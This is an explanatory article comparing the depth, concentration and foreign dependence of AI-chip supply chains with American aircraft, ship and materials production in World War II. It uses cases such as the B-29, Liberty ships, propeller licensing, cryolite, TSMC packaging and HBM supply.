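# Semiconductor supply chains compared with World War II weapons production

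## What supply-chain depth means and why chips are compared with wartime weapons

A supply chain is the series of firms, sites and countries that materials pass through to become a finished product. During the Second World War, the United States converted most of its manufacturing to war work, and within a few years its factories and shipyards were producing aircraft and ships at many times the pre-war rate. Some writers on artificial intelligence use this expansion as a guide to how fast a determined country could increase its supply of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. The total calculating capacity of these processors is called compute.

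The usual objection to the comparison is that the two industries have little in common. Weapons in the 1940s came from a short, largely domestic supply chain, whereas leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced processes in volume production, come from a global chain with many steps, some of which only one firm can perform. Hot Air's *The Two-Front Illusion*, a 2025 commentary on American war planning, draws the same contrast between weapons then and now. A Sherman tank's engine block could be cast and assembled within one regional corridor, because foundries and tool-and-die shops stood near the final assembly plants. The seeker in a modern anti-ship missile may need wafers from Japan, infrared detectors from France and firmware from Taiwan.

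Short domestic supply chains were only part of the American advantage. In *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study for a Washington defence institute, Hacker (2025) also credits the years the country had to mobilize before its costliest campaigns, a homeland mostly safe from attack, control of vast raw materials and the world's largest reserve of commercial capacity to convert. Even so, mobilization took several years, though planners had expected it to take 18 months. Hacker concludes that the episode is more useful as an aspiration than as a model. His study covers munitions, most of which are easier to make than a leading-edge chip.

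### Who draws the analogy, and what they infer

Officials also make the comparison, though they tend to cite the atomic bomb rather than bomber aircraft. In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a Manhattan Project-like programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the cognitive work people do). A year later the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI for science, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's in the executive order.

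Much of the argument is about money. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out that the United States borrowed over 60 per cent of its GDP during the Second World War, equivalent to more than $17 trillion today. He judged that AI investment of $1 trillion a year would be dramatic by comparison but not unprecedented. He thought building the necessary chip factories would be "intense, but doable", and wanted to bet more heavily on Japan and South Korea for them than on the United States. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) applies the peak shares of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project (0.4 per cent) and on NASA during the Apollo programme (0.8 per cent) to today's economy, which gives about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. It estimates that a project on the larger scale could bring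 the growth of compute forward by about two years. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that private commitments already exceed the inflation-adjusted cost of either programme and approach that of a mid-century rearmament.

Calculations like these show that a rich country can pay for accelerators, but not that anyone can deliver them. Berg and Ho assume a working supply chain, because they price accelerators at the going rate and check the result by extending the trend in the leading designer NVIDIA's sales to American customers. They warn that a war over Taiwan would make it less likely that NVIDIA could supply all the hardware.

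Others look to the war for lessons in organisation. Benson Pham's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, in the Hamiltonian Journal, proposes a National AGI Consortium modelled partly on the War Production Board, the agency that directed American industry from 1942. The consortium would speed up energy permits and grid connections, share computing time, pay for research that no single firm would fund and keep federal procurement competitive, but none of these tasks extends to suppliers in other countries.

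The boldest inferences from the wartime comparison concern factory conversion. In AI 2027, a forecasting scenario, superintelligent systems convert existing factories to make robots, much as wartime governments converted car plants to make planes and tanks, but faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arrives at a similar pace using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. American military planners once used such tables to study how fast industry could remobilize. From the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. He finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow this growth, because both make up a small fraction of output. The calculation assumes that the economy can produce every input it needs,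 which is disputed for leading-edge chips, and an input's share of total cost is a poor guide to what happens when that input is missing.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses wartime planes, tanks and synthetic rubber as reference cases for robots, and finds that in the most comparable cases a demand shock sped up production growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times. By the paper's count, the world makes about 3 million high-precision planetary reducers a year (gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb), and a humanoid robot needs six. That caps output at 500,000 humanoids a year, even if other parts such as cameras and batteries are plentiful. Denain and Rivière expect the cap to rise because "precision reducers are not semiconductors". Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and need no clean rooms.

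Some critics also object to the analogy for reasons other than supply. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that private greed and risky finance drive the current race, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Tooze may well be right about motives, but that doesn't settle whether a mobilized country could get the parts.

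### Five properties behind the word "depth"

Someone who calls a supply chain "deep" may have any of five things in mind, and they can vary independently.

Supply-chain depth, in the strict sense, is the number of successive tiers between raw material and finished product. A tier is a supplier's distance from the final product. Tier 1 sells to the final maker, tier 2 sells to tier 1, and so on back to the mine. Breadth is the number of different suppliers or inputs at a given tier.

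Concentration describes how unevenly suppliers share a market. The common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Four firms with a quarter each give 2,500, while four firms with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give 9,412.

Foreign share is the proportion of inputs, usually measured by value, that comes from abroad. For the United States, much of it consists of allied inputs, which are the materials, parts, machines, services and know-how that a country gets from friendly countries.

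The last property is the difficulty of substitution. Economists express it as an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another, where zero means it cannot do so at all. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) argues that a supplier's power over its customers depends on market share, switching costs, inventories, the time needed to build new capacity, and the qualification period, during which a factory tests a new supplier's product before relying on it.

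A single-source input is one that only one firm or site can currently supply to the required standard. "Chokepoint" is a slightly broader term for a step with so few suppliers that losing them would stop or sharply cut final output.

An invented product shows how much the five can differ. Suppose two workshops each make 1,000 lanterns a week and sell them for $20 apiece.

| | Steel lantern | Glass lantern |
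|---|---|---|
| Tiers behind the workshop | 6 | 1 |
| Suppliers at each tier | 10, of equal size | 1 |
| HHI at each tier | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Foreign share of value | 40% | 0.25% |
| Time to replace a lost supplier | 1 week | 40 weeks |

The steel lantern starts as ore and passes through smelters, rolling mills and stamping shops. A fire at any one supplier cuts the workshop's output by a tenth for a week, a loss of 100 lanterns. The glass workshop makes everything itself except the wick, which costs 5 cents and comes from a foreign firm, the only one that knows how to treat the fibre. If that firm burns down when the workshop has four weeks of wicks in store, the workshop uses up its stock and then stops production for 36 weeks. It loses 36,000 lanterns, worth $720,000, because it can't get $1,800 of wicks.

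The lantern with the deep supply chain is safe and the one with the shallow chain is fragile, so anyone judging by foreign share would have worried about the wrong one. A closed border would change this, because foreign steel suppliers that fail one at a time in peacetime might all become unavailable at once in a war.

Depth itself causes some harm, mainly through delay and poor visibility. An instruction to expand production has to pass back through each tier. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders first, but, as Hot Air's commentary points out, it cannot compel delivery from suppliers the government has not identified, and tracing them often takes months. Moving one tier also does not bring along the tiers behind it. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim, who worked on the American chip-subsidy programme, recalls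 the theory that suppliers would follow the big chip factories, or fabs, to the United States. Taiwanese suppliers told him to come back when there was a third fab, because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan.

### How firms make an AI accelerator

Four stages matter for the comparison. The first is design, in which engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors and check that the layout will work. The company that designs an accelerator often owns no factory and sends the finished design to a manufacturer.

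The next stage is logic fabrication, the making of the processor itself. A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, prints a pattern on it with light, etches away some material, deposits more, and repeats the cycle to build up layers. Marciniak cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. The finest layers require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines. Less demanding layers need only DUV lithography, an older method that uses deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength.

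Meanwhile, other fabs make memory. An accelerator can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and place the stacks beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, calls its version CoWoS.

The stage with the least capacity limits the output of the whole supply chain. A firm with enough processors for 100 accelerators a month, memory for 80 and packaging for 60 will ship 60, and building another logic fab would not increase that number. In 2024, Aschenbrenner named packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than logic fabs, as the near-term limits.

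### The chain behind the machines

Wafers, photoresist and memory belong to the product's supply chain because making each AI chip consumes some of them. Lithography and etching machines stay in the factory and have their own supply chains. ASML, which makes lithography machines, relies on specialised optical, laser, mechanical and electronic firms, for instance. The number of tiers in an AI chip's supply chain therefore depends heavily on whether the count includes the equipment's suppliers.

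A fab that loses its supply of photoresist halts when its stores run out, but one that can buy no more lithography machines can keep using those it has as long as it can get spare parts and service engineers. These engineers have tacit knowledge, skill gained through experience that drawings and manuals do not fully convey. Without new machines, however, the fab cannot expand. A country might therefore maintain its chip output but be unable to raise it, and the point of a mobilization is to raise output. Raising weapons output in the 1940s also required new machinery, but the United States had many machine-tool makers at home.

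In March 2026, Tesla, SpaceX and xAI announced a plan called Terafab to put every stage of production under one roof. Such a plant would shorten the product's supply chain, but its owners would still have to buy the manufacturing machines unless they learned to build those too.

Economic models tend to represent the difficulty of expanding quickly as a price. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, assumes that the cost of rapid expansion rises far more steeply for compute than for ordinary capital, with an exponent of 4 rather than 2. Its two-year timescale for expansion fits a survey of 635 fab projects, in which the time from construction to production averaged between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. A steep price is a fair way to represent an overbooked supplier, but it fits a blockaded supplier less well because buyers may get nothing even if they bid more.

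### Three versions of the question

Whether one nation's mobilization could raise compute output depends on what its allies are doing at the time.

Suppose first that allies cooperate. The United States supplies money, orders and priority, and firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands expand alongside American ones. Aschenbrenner has something like this in mind when he favours fabs in allied countries, and Campanella and Haigh (2025) argue that existing alliances are the only viable way for the United States to make its chip supply less vulnerable. The pace of expansion then depends on how quickly the slowest essential supplier can grow. But Hacker notes that allies will want some of the output, and that American and allied forces may have to defend the supply routes.

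In a harder version, the United States loses some allies' supplies and keeps the rest. Most writers have a war over Taiwan in mind. The answer then depends on which country drops out, whether anyone else makes the same things and how long stocks last. The OECD estimates that five economies account for about three-quarters of the value added in semiconductors, but warns that such figures can hide much higher concentration in particular products that have no substitute. Losing a country with a small share of the total could therefore do more damage than losing one with a large share.

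The strictest version of the test allows no foreign inputs. Foreign machines already in American fabs would remain, so output would not necessarily fall to zero on the first day. But expansion would have to wait for domestic versions of every missing material, part and machine. Campanella and Haigh write that ASML "cannot simply be recreated overnight", which leaves open whether the work would take five years or twenty. The United States did not meet this test in the 1940s either. Its government kept a list of strategic materials, officially defined as those that were essential to defence and had to come wholly or largely from abroad.

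## Production records: where 1940s aircraft and ships got their parts and materials

American factories delivered about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,318 in 1944. The later aircraft were much heavier, so output measured by airframe weight rose about 45-fold, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the Army Air Forces. The records show that the supply chain was mostly domestic but long, with thousands of suppliers, although the growth is usually attributed to a short, domestic chain. The factories also depended on foreign ores that the United States could not mine in nearly the quantities it needed.

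### A B-29 traced back to its ore

The B-29 was a four-engined long-range bomber. Four main plants assembled it: Boeing's in Renton and Wichita, Bell's in Marietta, Georgia, and Martin's in Omaha. Nuclear Companion, a history website, has used government records of 1945 and 1946 to compile an incomplete list of the plants that supplied them. The list has about 240 entries, all in the United States, but those records were lists of American war plants and would not have included foreign suppliers.

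One supply chain can be traced from the outer wing back to the mine. The Murray Corporation of America made wings, wing tips and ailerons in Scranton, Pennsylvania. The Wesel Manufacturing Company, also in Scranton, machined bomber parts for Murray and made the jigs that held the parts in place. Mills supplied shops like Wesel's with aluminium sheet, forgings and extrusions (lengths of metal squeezed through a shaped die). The mills bought ingot from smelters, and the smelters bought alumina, a white powder made from bauxite, from refineries. The refineries bought the bauxite from mines. The ore was therefore six tiers from final assembly, and counting the suppliers behind the machine tools would add more.

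Other supply chains led abroad within a few steps. General Electric's plant in Everett, Massachusetts, made turbo-superchargers, whose hottest parts needed alloys of chromium, nickel and cobalt. The Macallen Company of South Boston made mica parts, and a firm in Cambridge supplied diamond-tipped cutting tools. The United States imported more than half of its supply of each of these minerals.

The list includes a surprisingly wide range of companies. The Linotype Parts Company made retainers for propeller springs, and a chair company in Tacoma built wooden assemblies. The Seth Thomas clock company and the Singer sewing-machine company are also on the list. Firms like these could take part because much of the work was ordinary machining, pressing and wiring to someone else's drawings.

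A twin-engined B-25 bomber had about 165,000 parts, not counting its rivets or the parts inside its engines and instruments, while a car of the time had about 5,000. According to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, Ford divided the four-engined B-24, which it built at Willow Run near Detroit, into 11 major assemblies and then into 69 subassemblies, and used these to plan the order of construction. The number of parts is a fair guide to how much labour assembly took, but a poor guide to supply risk, because hundreds of shops could make a simple part such as a bracket.

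### How many suppliers there were

Popular accounts often say the B-29 had 1,400 or more contractors, while *The Production Record* says only that the plane's subcontractors ran "into the thousands". It also reports that Consolidated Vultee, which designed the B-24, depended on as many as 100 subcontractors. Nuclear Companion concludes that the B-24 relied on far fewer firms than the B-29, but the two figures aren't comparable. The B-24 figure counts only firms that worked directly for Consolidated Vultee. Some of those firms hired subcontractors of their own, and Ford, Douglas and North American also built B-24s. The B-29 figure covers every manufacturer in the programme and probably more than one tier of suppliers.

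The official history also repeats an estimate that the aircraft industry had more than 162,000 subcontractors, which is hard to take literally. Almost 2.1 million people worked in the industry in December 1943, and more than 1.3 million of them worked for prime contractors, which held direct government contracts. That leaves an average of about five workers per subcontractor. The estimate may count subcontracts rather than firms, or include many shops that did only occasional aircraft work. Subcontractors' share of the work is a more reliable measure. They produced roughly 30 per cent of wartime airframe weight and possibly as much as 40 per cent of engines.

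There were far fewer prime contractors. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 81 plants making airframes, engines and propellers at the end of 1943, and five more in Canada. Fourteen companies produced about 95 per cent of airframes by weight between 1940 and 1944, and the largest, Douglas, produced 15 per cent. Their shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 950, where a single supplier would give 10,000.

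Even so, having many suppliers did not ensure that parts arrived on time. *Part 2* of an Air Force case study (Prichard, 2022) describes how slow deliveries of key parts delayed the B-29. When General Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, visited the Kansas plants in March 1944, he called the situation a disgrace. Senior officers and more than 600 contractors and subcontractors then came to Kansas to collect missing parts from around the country and get the aircraft ready. About 150 bombers left for Asia within roughly a month. A bomber missing one component was as useless to Arnold as an accelerator without its memory is to a data centre, but he could find the missing parts within the United States.

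A supply chain with many companies could still depend heavily on one plant for a particular part. The B-29 had thousands of suppliers, but Nuclear Companion credits General Motors' Fisher Body plant in Cleveland with 13,772 engine nacelles, the housings around the engines. At four per aircraft, that is enough for 3,443 B-29s, and the services accepted 3,760 by the end of August 1945. Losing that plant would have severely disrupted production for months.

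### What the government bought separately

Boeing bought only some of what went into a B-29. The government ordered many engines, propellers, guns, radios and other items from their makers and delivered them to the assembly plants. The army's cost sheets listed much of this government-furnished equipment in columns separate from the airframe. An assembler's own list of suppliers therefore left out some of the hardest items to make.

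The arrangement let the government move scarce engines from one aircraft programme to another. It also helped standardize parts, because a joint committee of the army, the navy and the British could agree on one type of pump or radio for several aircraft. But it made the government responsible for getting every component to the right plant at the right time. *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of an official statistical digest, describes some components as "very nearly as critical as the complete aircraft", and the Army Air Forces tracked engines and propellers in separate reports. In 1940 and 1941, late propellers delayed aircraft that were otherwise finished.

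Several of these components had a single supplier, or close to it, when the expansion began. "Expansion of Aircraft Production," a chapter in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes the suppliers. Hamilton Standard told the Air Corps early in 1940 that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers. Cleveland Pneumatic Tool and Bendix made practically all the shock-absorbing struts for landing gear and held all the patents. Sperry was the original supplier of gun turrets, and the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the country's only producer of aluminium.

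The wartime supply chain had chokepoints, and officials often had to press hard to clear them. They added five strut makers, including Ford and the Hughes Tool Company, and four turret makers, including General Electric. The largest change was in propellers. Hamilton Standard made 233,021 of the 807,424 propellers that the services accepted by August 1945. Nash-Kelvinator, which made cars and refrigerators, built 158,134 under licence from Hamilton Standard, and other licensees included Frigidaire and the typewriter maker Remington Rand.

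The concentration index for propellers is about 1,700 when calculated by manufacturer and roughly 6,000 when calculated by design. The design figure is higher because about four in five propellers were hydraulic, and nearly all of those followed Hamilton Standard's design. The country still depended on that design, but not on Hamilton Standard's own factories. Licensing a chipmaking machine can reduce dependence on its maker's factories in the same way only if the licensee can also get the parts and learn the tacit knowledge.

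### The Liberty ship

The Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, had a simpler supply chain. Its main material was steel plate from American mills. Workers welded the plates into large sections beside the slipway, and cranes lifted the sections into place. This let many crews work on one ship at once and reduced the time each hull spent on the slipway, the scarcest space in a yard.

By 1940 the best engine for a new ship was a steam turbine, but few firms could make turbines or cut the precise gears they needed, and the navy had already claimed most of that capacity. The Maritime Commission therefore chose an old-fashioned piston steam engine for the Liberty ships it ordered. Eighteen companies eventually built the engine to a common design with interchangeable parts. The ships were slower as a result, making only about 11 knots.

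Shipyards completed 7 Liberty ships by the end of 1941, 597 in 1942 and 1,238 in 1943, according to figures Morgan collected for the US Bureau of Mines in *Strategic Materials in World War II* (1983). In 1944 the yards began to deliver the Victory ship, a faster, turbine-driven successor, and completed 104 that year.

Using the old engine avoided the shortage of turbines and gears but made the ships slower. That was tolerable because a slow ship can still carry a full cargo. Chipmakers can make a similar trade by using older processes, but the same amount of compute then requires more chips and more electricity.

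### Why so many firms could share the work

The first method was to build the same aircraft in several places. In the autumn of 1940 the Air Corps formed a pool of manufacturers to build the B-24. Ford was to make kits of parts at Willow Run for Consolidated to assemble in Fort Worth and Douglas in Tulsa. Ford's contract soon grew to include complete aircraft, and North American later built the bomber in Dallas. Including Consolidated's home plant in San Diego, five plants built the B-24. Boeing, Douglas and Vega formed a similar pool for the B-17.

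To copy the B-24 bomber, Ford needed drawings that outsiders could follow. It found drawings for only about 80 per cent of the aircraft, and many contradicted one another. Aircraft firms were used to building in small batches, and their foremen remembered much of the information missing from the drawings. Ford redrew the whole aircraft, turning about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000.

This got only some of the tacit knowledge onto paper. *The Production Record* notes that Ford got into production later than most airframe makers and needed more help from them than it had expected. In September 1943 the army's procurement command seriously suggested that the government take over the management of Willow Run. The plant recovered and eventually delivered 6,791 complete B-24s and 1,893 kits. Cost estimators still use the period to study how learning transfers between production sites. Johnstone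 (2022), for example, draws on the cost history of wartime bombers in *Second Source Manufacturing*.

Pratt & Whitney licensed its engine designs to other companies, while Wright preferred to build branch plants that it controlled. Pratt & Whitney made 130,117 engines itself by August 1945, and Buick, Chevrolet, Ford and Nash-Kelvinator made another 209,154 to its designs. Wright and its two licensees made 218,632. The official history concludes that licensing was the better way to raise output, and these figures support that conclusion, although Wright had been ahead in horsepower until 1941.

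The car industry is the best-known case of conversion. It built well over half of all wartime aircraft engines, and by June 1942 about 66 per cent of its machine tools were on war work. But *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about as long as building a new engine plant, roughly 23 months, because the special machinery took that long to make. When Ford prepared to build Pratt & Whitney engines, it already had only about a tenth of the tools it needed.

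Many car firms did not use their old factories at all. Dodge made B-29 engines in a new government-financed plant in Chicago with as much floor space as the whole American aircraft-engine industry had occupied at the start of 1941. Its 18,349 engines would have been enough for every B-29 accepted by August 1945, not counting spares. The car firms contributed valuable managers, engineers, toolmakers and experience of mass production. But forecasts that superintelligent systems will convert today's factories faster than wartime governments did should start from the 23 months, rather than from the idea that car plants simply switched to making bombers.

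The government also had direct power over almost everyone involved. If a firm would not share its work, the government could finance a rival, withhold materials or refuse to buy the firm's products. The companies that held the patents on struts and propellers were American and sold mainly to buyers the government could influence, whereas ASML and many of its key suppliers are foreign.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan rationed metal

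As more factories opened, materials replaced floor space as the main worry. In March 1942 a senior War Department official told the White House that Ford could double its daily output of 2,000-horsepower engines if it could get the aluminium. At the time, manufacturers obtained metal through priority ratings. A high rating moved an order up the queue, but nothing limited highly rated orders to what the mills could supply. Agencies gave out more and more top ratings, and firms hoarded the metal they got.

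The Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board adopted in the second quarter of 1943, replaced the queue for steel, copper and aluminium with a budget. Every quarter the army, the navy, the Maritime Commission and other claimants told the Board how much of each metal their programmes would need, and in what shapes. The Board compared the total with expected supply and cut the claims to fit. Each claimant divided its allotment among its prime contractors, who passed on a share with every order they placed, and so on down the tiers of suppliers. Mills filled orders that carried a valid allotment before any others. The Board allotted metal directly to manufacturers of standard goods that went to many customers.

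If an air force wants 300 bombers in a quarter and each needs 10 tons of aluminium, about what a B-17 used, it needs 3,000 tons. If it receives only 2,400 tons, it has to plan for 240 bombers. The makers of wings, engines and turrets then get enough metal for 240 sets, so nobody uses scarce sheet on wings for bombers that will never have engines.

A system like this works well when the scarce resource is divisible and has less important uses. In 1939 the car industry consumed 18 per cent of the country's steel, 13.7 per cent of its copper and 9.7 per cent of its aluminium, and officials could redirect that metal once they stopped car production. In January 1942 the War Department was still complaining that the navy used aluminium for soda fountains and lockers. If only one plant can make a component, officials with a similar plan can choose who receives it, but they can't get more of it by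 stopping less important production elsewhere.

The Board's choice of metals suggests that it saw the general constraint in the basic materials that almost every weapon needed. Even there, the shortage was often of particular shapes. Aircraft plants could run out of forgings, extrusions and high-strength sheet even when total aluminium output met the estimates. People at the time disagreed about the cause. Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, blamed delays in March 1943 on poor management, and officials at the War Production Board accused manufacturers of hoarding and bad ordering. The Army Air Forces insisted that materials were short.

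After the summer of 1943, aluminium limited aircraft production only in isolated cases. *The Production Record* credits this partly to the plan and partly to better methods of shaping the metal. New smelters must also have helped, since the country's aluminium capacity more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943. The plan's own effect is hard to determine because it arrived just as the new supply did.

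### How much of the material came from abroad

The supply chain looks almost self-sufficient in aluminium and steel, but not in the minor minerals. Morgan grouped metals and minerals by the share of American needs that imports met in 1942, 1943 and 1944. Some entries cover several related minerals.

| Share imported | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 35 | Coal, petroleum, iron ore, bauxite, aluminium |
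| 25–50% | 10 | Copper, lead, zinc, vanadium |
| 50–75% | 10 | Manganese, tin, tungsten, sheet mica |
| 75–100% | 18 | Chromite, cobalt, nickel, quartz crystal, diamonds, cryolite |

In Morgan's table, imports met more than half of the need for 28 of the 73 entries, and more than 90 per cent for chromite, nickel, quartz crystal and cryolite. The online text runs the table's last two groups together, but each is in alphabetical order, so a reader can separate them.

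Factories used most of these minerals in small quantities but could not easily do without them. Thin plates of quartz, mostly from Brazil, kept military radios on frequency. Industrial diamonds, largely from the Belgian Congo, shaped grinding wheels and drew fine wire. Sheet mica, for which India was the main source, insulated spark plugs and radio valves. Chromite ore supplied the chromium for stainless and heat-resistant steels.

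Cryolite was the closest equivalent to a modern chokepoint. Smelters dissolve alumina in molten cryolite to extract aluminium by electrolysis, and the only large natural deposit was in Greenland. Morgan places aluminium in the most self-sufficient group, even though smelting it required a mineral from the least self-sufficient one. Manufacturers could make synthetic cryolite from fluorspar, which the United States mined domestically, so losing the Greenland mine would have been serious but probably would not have stopped aluminium production.

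Bateman, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2009), wrote that the United States imported some sixty minerals from 53 countries and got 27 of them only from abroad. Morgan marks only about a dozen as more than 90 per cent imported. Some of the difference may come from how finely each author divided the minerals. *Minerals at War*, a history from the Washington institute CSIS, also counts 53 countries, values the imports at about $2 billion, and reports that only 3 of the 15 materials in the wartime stockpile came from domestic sources.

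Two billion dollars is about 1 per cent of the $183 billion American munitions programme. The comparison is loose, because civilian industry used some of the minerals too, but no plausible correction would make the share large. Without those imports, the United States could not have made radios or high-grade steel on the same scale, even though its war economy would have looked almost completely self-sufficient if foreign dependence were measured by value.

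The United States had several ways to keep minerals coming. American companies owned many foreign mines, as Morgan points out, and the Allies controlled most of the shipping that producers needed to reach any buyer. According to CSIS, the Bureau of Mines and the State Department investigated 440 deposits in Latin America, and the government paid for a nickel mine in Cuba and for machinery in the Congo's copper and cobalt mines. These supplies were insecure early in the war, when enemy submarines and aircraft sank Allied ships faster than yards could replace them, so the Liberty ships were partly a way to protect the ore supply.

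The records therefore support calling manufacturing and most raw materials by weight "largely domestic", but not every essential input. Apart from natural rubber, which Japan's conquests cut off, most of the exceptions were ores. A country can store ore for years, and it can often open another mine or use a substitute. The foreign inputs to AI chips include machines and finished components, which are harder to store, obtain from a new source or replace with a substitute.

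### Money and designs from abroad

Allied countries also helped to build the American aircraft industry before the United States entered the war. Britain and France urgently needed aircraft, so from 1938 onwards they placed large orders and paid for new factory space. By February 1941 they had committed about $123 million to plant expansion, which increased American aircraft engine capacity about fourfold. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that British and French money brought the peak of aircraft production forward by as much as a year. Canada sold aluminium to the United States and built 5,254 of the aircraft in the American total.

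Some of the best-known American weapons began as foreign designs. In June 1940 the British offered the Rolls-Royce Merlin, the engine of the Spitfire fighter, for production in the United States. Henry Ford refused to make engines for the British, so the government turned to Packard, a luxury car maker, which signed a contract that September. Packard first ran its Merlins on the test stand in August 1941, began volume production in 1942, and had made 54,714 engines by August 1945. *The Production Record* lists these among Pratt & Whitney's licensed engines, but Packard's license came from Rolls-Royce, as the preceding chapter makes clear.

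The Liberty ship had a British origin too. A British mission ordered 60 cargo ships from American yards in December 1940 and brought plans for a simple steamer with a piston engine. The Maritime Commission adapted the design for welding and American working methods, and a yard in Baltimore launched the first Liberty ship in September 1941.

The US Navy's main light anti-aircraft guns were designed in neutral countries. In November 1940 it adopted the 20-millimetre Oerlikon, a Swiss design that reached the United States by way of Britain, and American factories were making it by mid-1941. The navy licensed the Swedish 40-millimetre Bofors in June 1941. Engineers had to convert the metric drawings to inches and adapt a gun that relied on skilled hand-fitting, and the first American-made ones followed early in 1942. Volume then rose quickly. Morgan's figures, which combine the two guns with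 an older American weapon, are 915 by the end of 1941 and 31,833 in 1942.

In each case the first American product appeared about seven to fourteen months after the decision or offer. The recipients got a finished, working design and often help from its developers. They could also make nearly all the parts with American tools and workers. An American company that received complete drawings for an EUV lithography machine would have only the design unless ASML and its suppliers cooperated.

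Expanding production of a licensed design was slow even with that help. When Merlin engines ran short in 1944, the government paid for a $40 million plant at Muskegon, Michigan, and a smaller one for Packard in Toledo. Packard had already been making the engine for more than two years, but planners did not expect either plant to reach full production until 1945.

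## Supplier surveys: where an AI chip gets its parts, materials and machines

Packard could build a British aircraft engine in Detroit because American firms made nearly all the parts and tools it needed. No country today could get nearly all the parts and tools for an AI accelerator from its own firms. NVIDIA's Rubin is a good example to trace because TSMC makes it on its 3-nanometre process and it uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA designs the chip in California and sells it, but most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

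### Packaging, memory and logic

The last difficult step is advanced packaging. In TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) process, workers mount the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a slice of silicon with very fine wiring. They then fix the slice to a larger board, the substrate, which connects it to the rest of the computer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts TSMC's share of this work at 90 per cent.

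A step with one dominant firm can still grow quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses trade estimates that put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Capacity grew nearly fivefold, slightly faster than American aircraft deliveries grew between 1940 and 1944. Packaging was easier to expand than most steps because its wiring is much coarser than the processor's, and because nothing cut TSMC off from its own suppliers.

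Only three firms make HBM for the leading accelerators: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). In the first quarter, SK hynix had 58 per cent and Samsung 21. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export data that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

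According to the same article, SK hynix lost ground because its HBM4 had trouble with signal timing, customers took longer to approve it, and volume production slipped to the third quarter. So for some months the market leader was not a fully qualified source of the newest part. Having three suppliers is safer than having one, but each has to qualify again with every new generation.

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips, or processors, at roughly 90 per cent. Samsung and Intel also run advanced processes, but engineers lay out a design for one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the layout and testing it again. TSMC is therefore the single source of Rubin's processor.

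### How much of the supply AI already uses

For years, AI companies could get more processors by outbidding phone makers for the same production lines. Epoch AI estimated how far this had gone in 2025 by comparing the world's supply of each component with the amount used by four chip designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon).

For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3- to 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up to include other makers, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It measured packaging in wafers and HBM in dollars, starting from Micron's published estimates of the HBM market. It also adjusted the dates, because a fab makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment.

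The four designers used over 90 per cent of the packaging and HBM but only about 12 per cent of the advanced logic. Doubling their output that year would have required about a quarter of the world's advanced logic wafers, which they might have been able to buy, and over 180 per cent of the packaging and HBM that existed.

Companies don't publish how many accelerators they make, so Epoch AI inferred the numbers from revenue, assumed prices and estimated chip sizes. It ran the calculation many times with different values for these inputs. The shares could easily be off by several points, but no plausible error would close the gap between 12 and 90 per cent.

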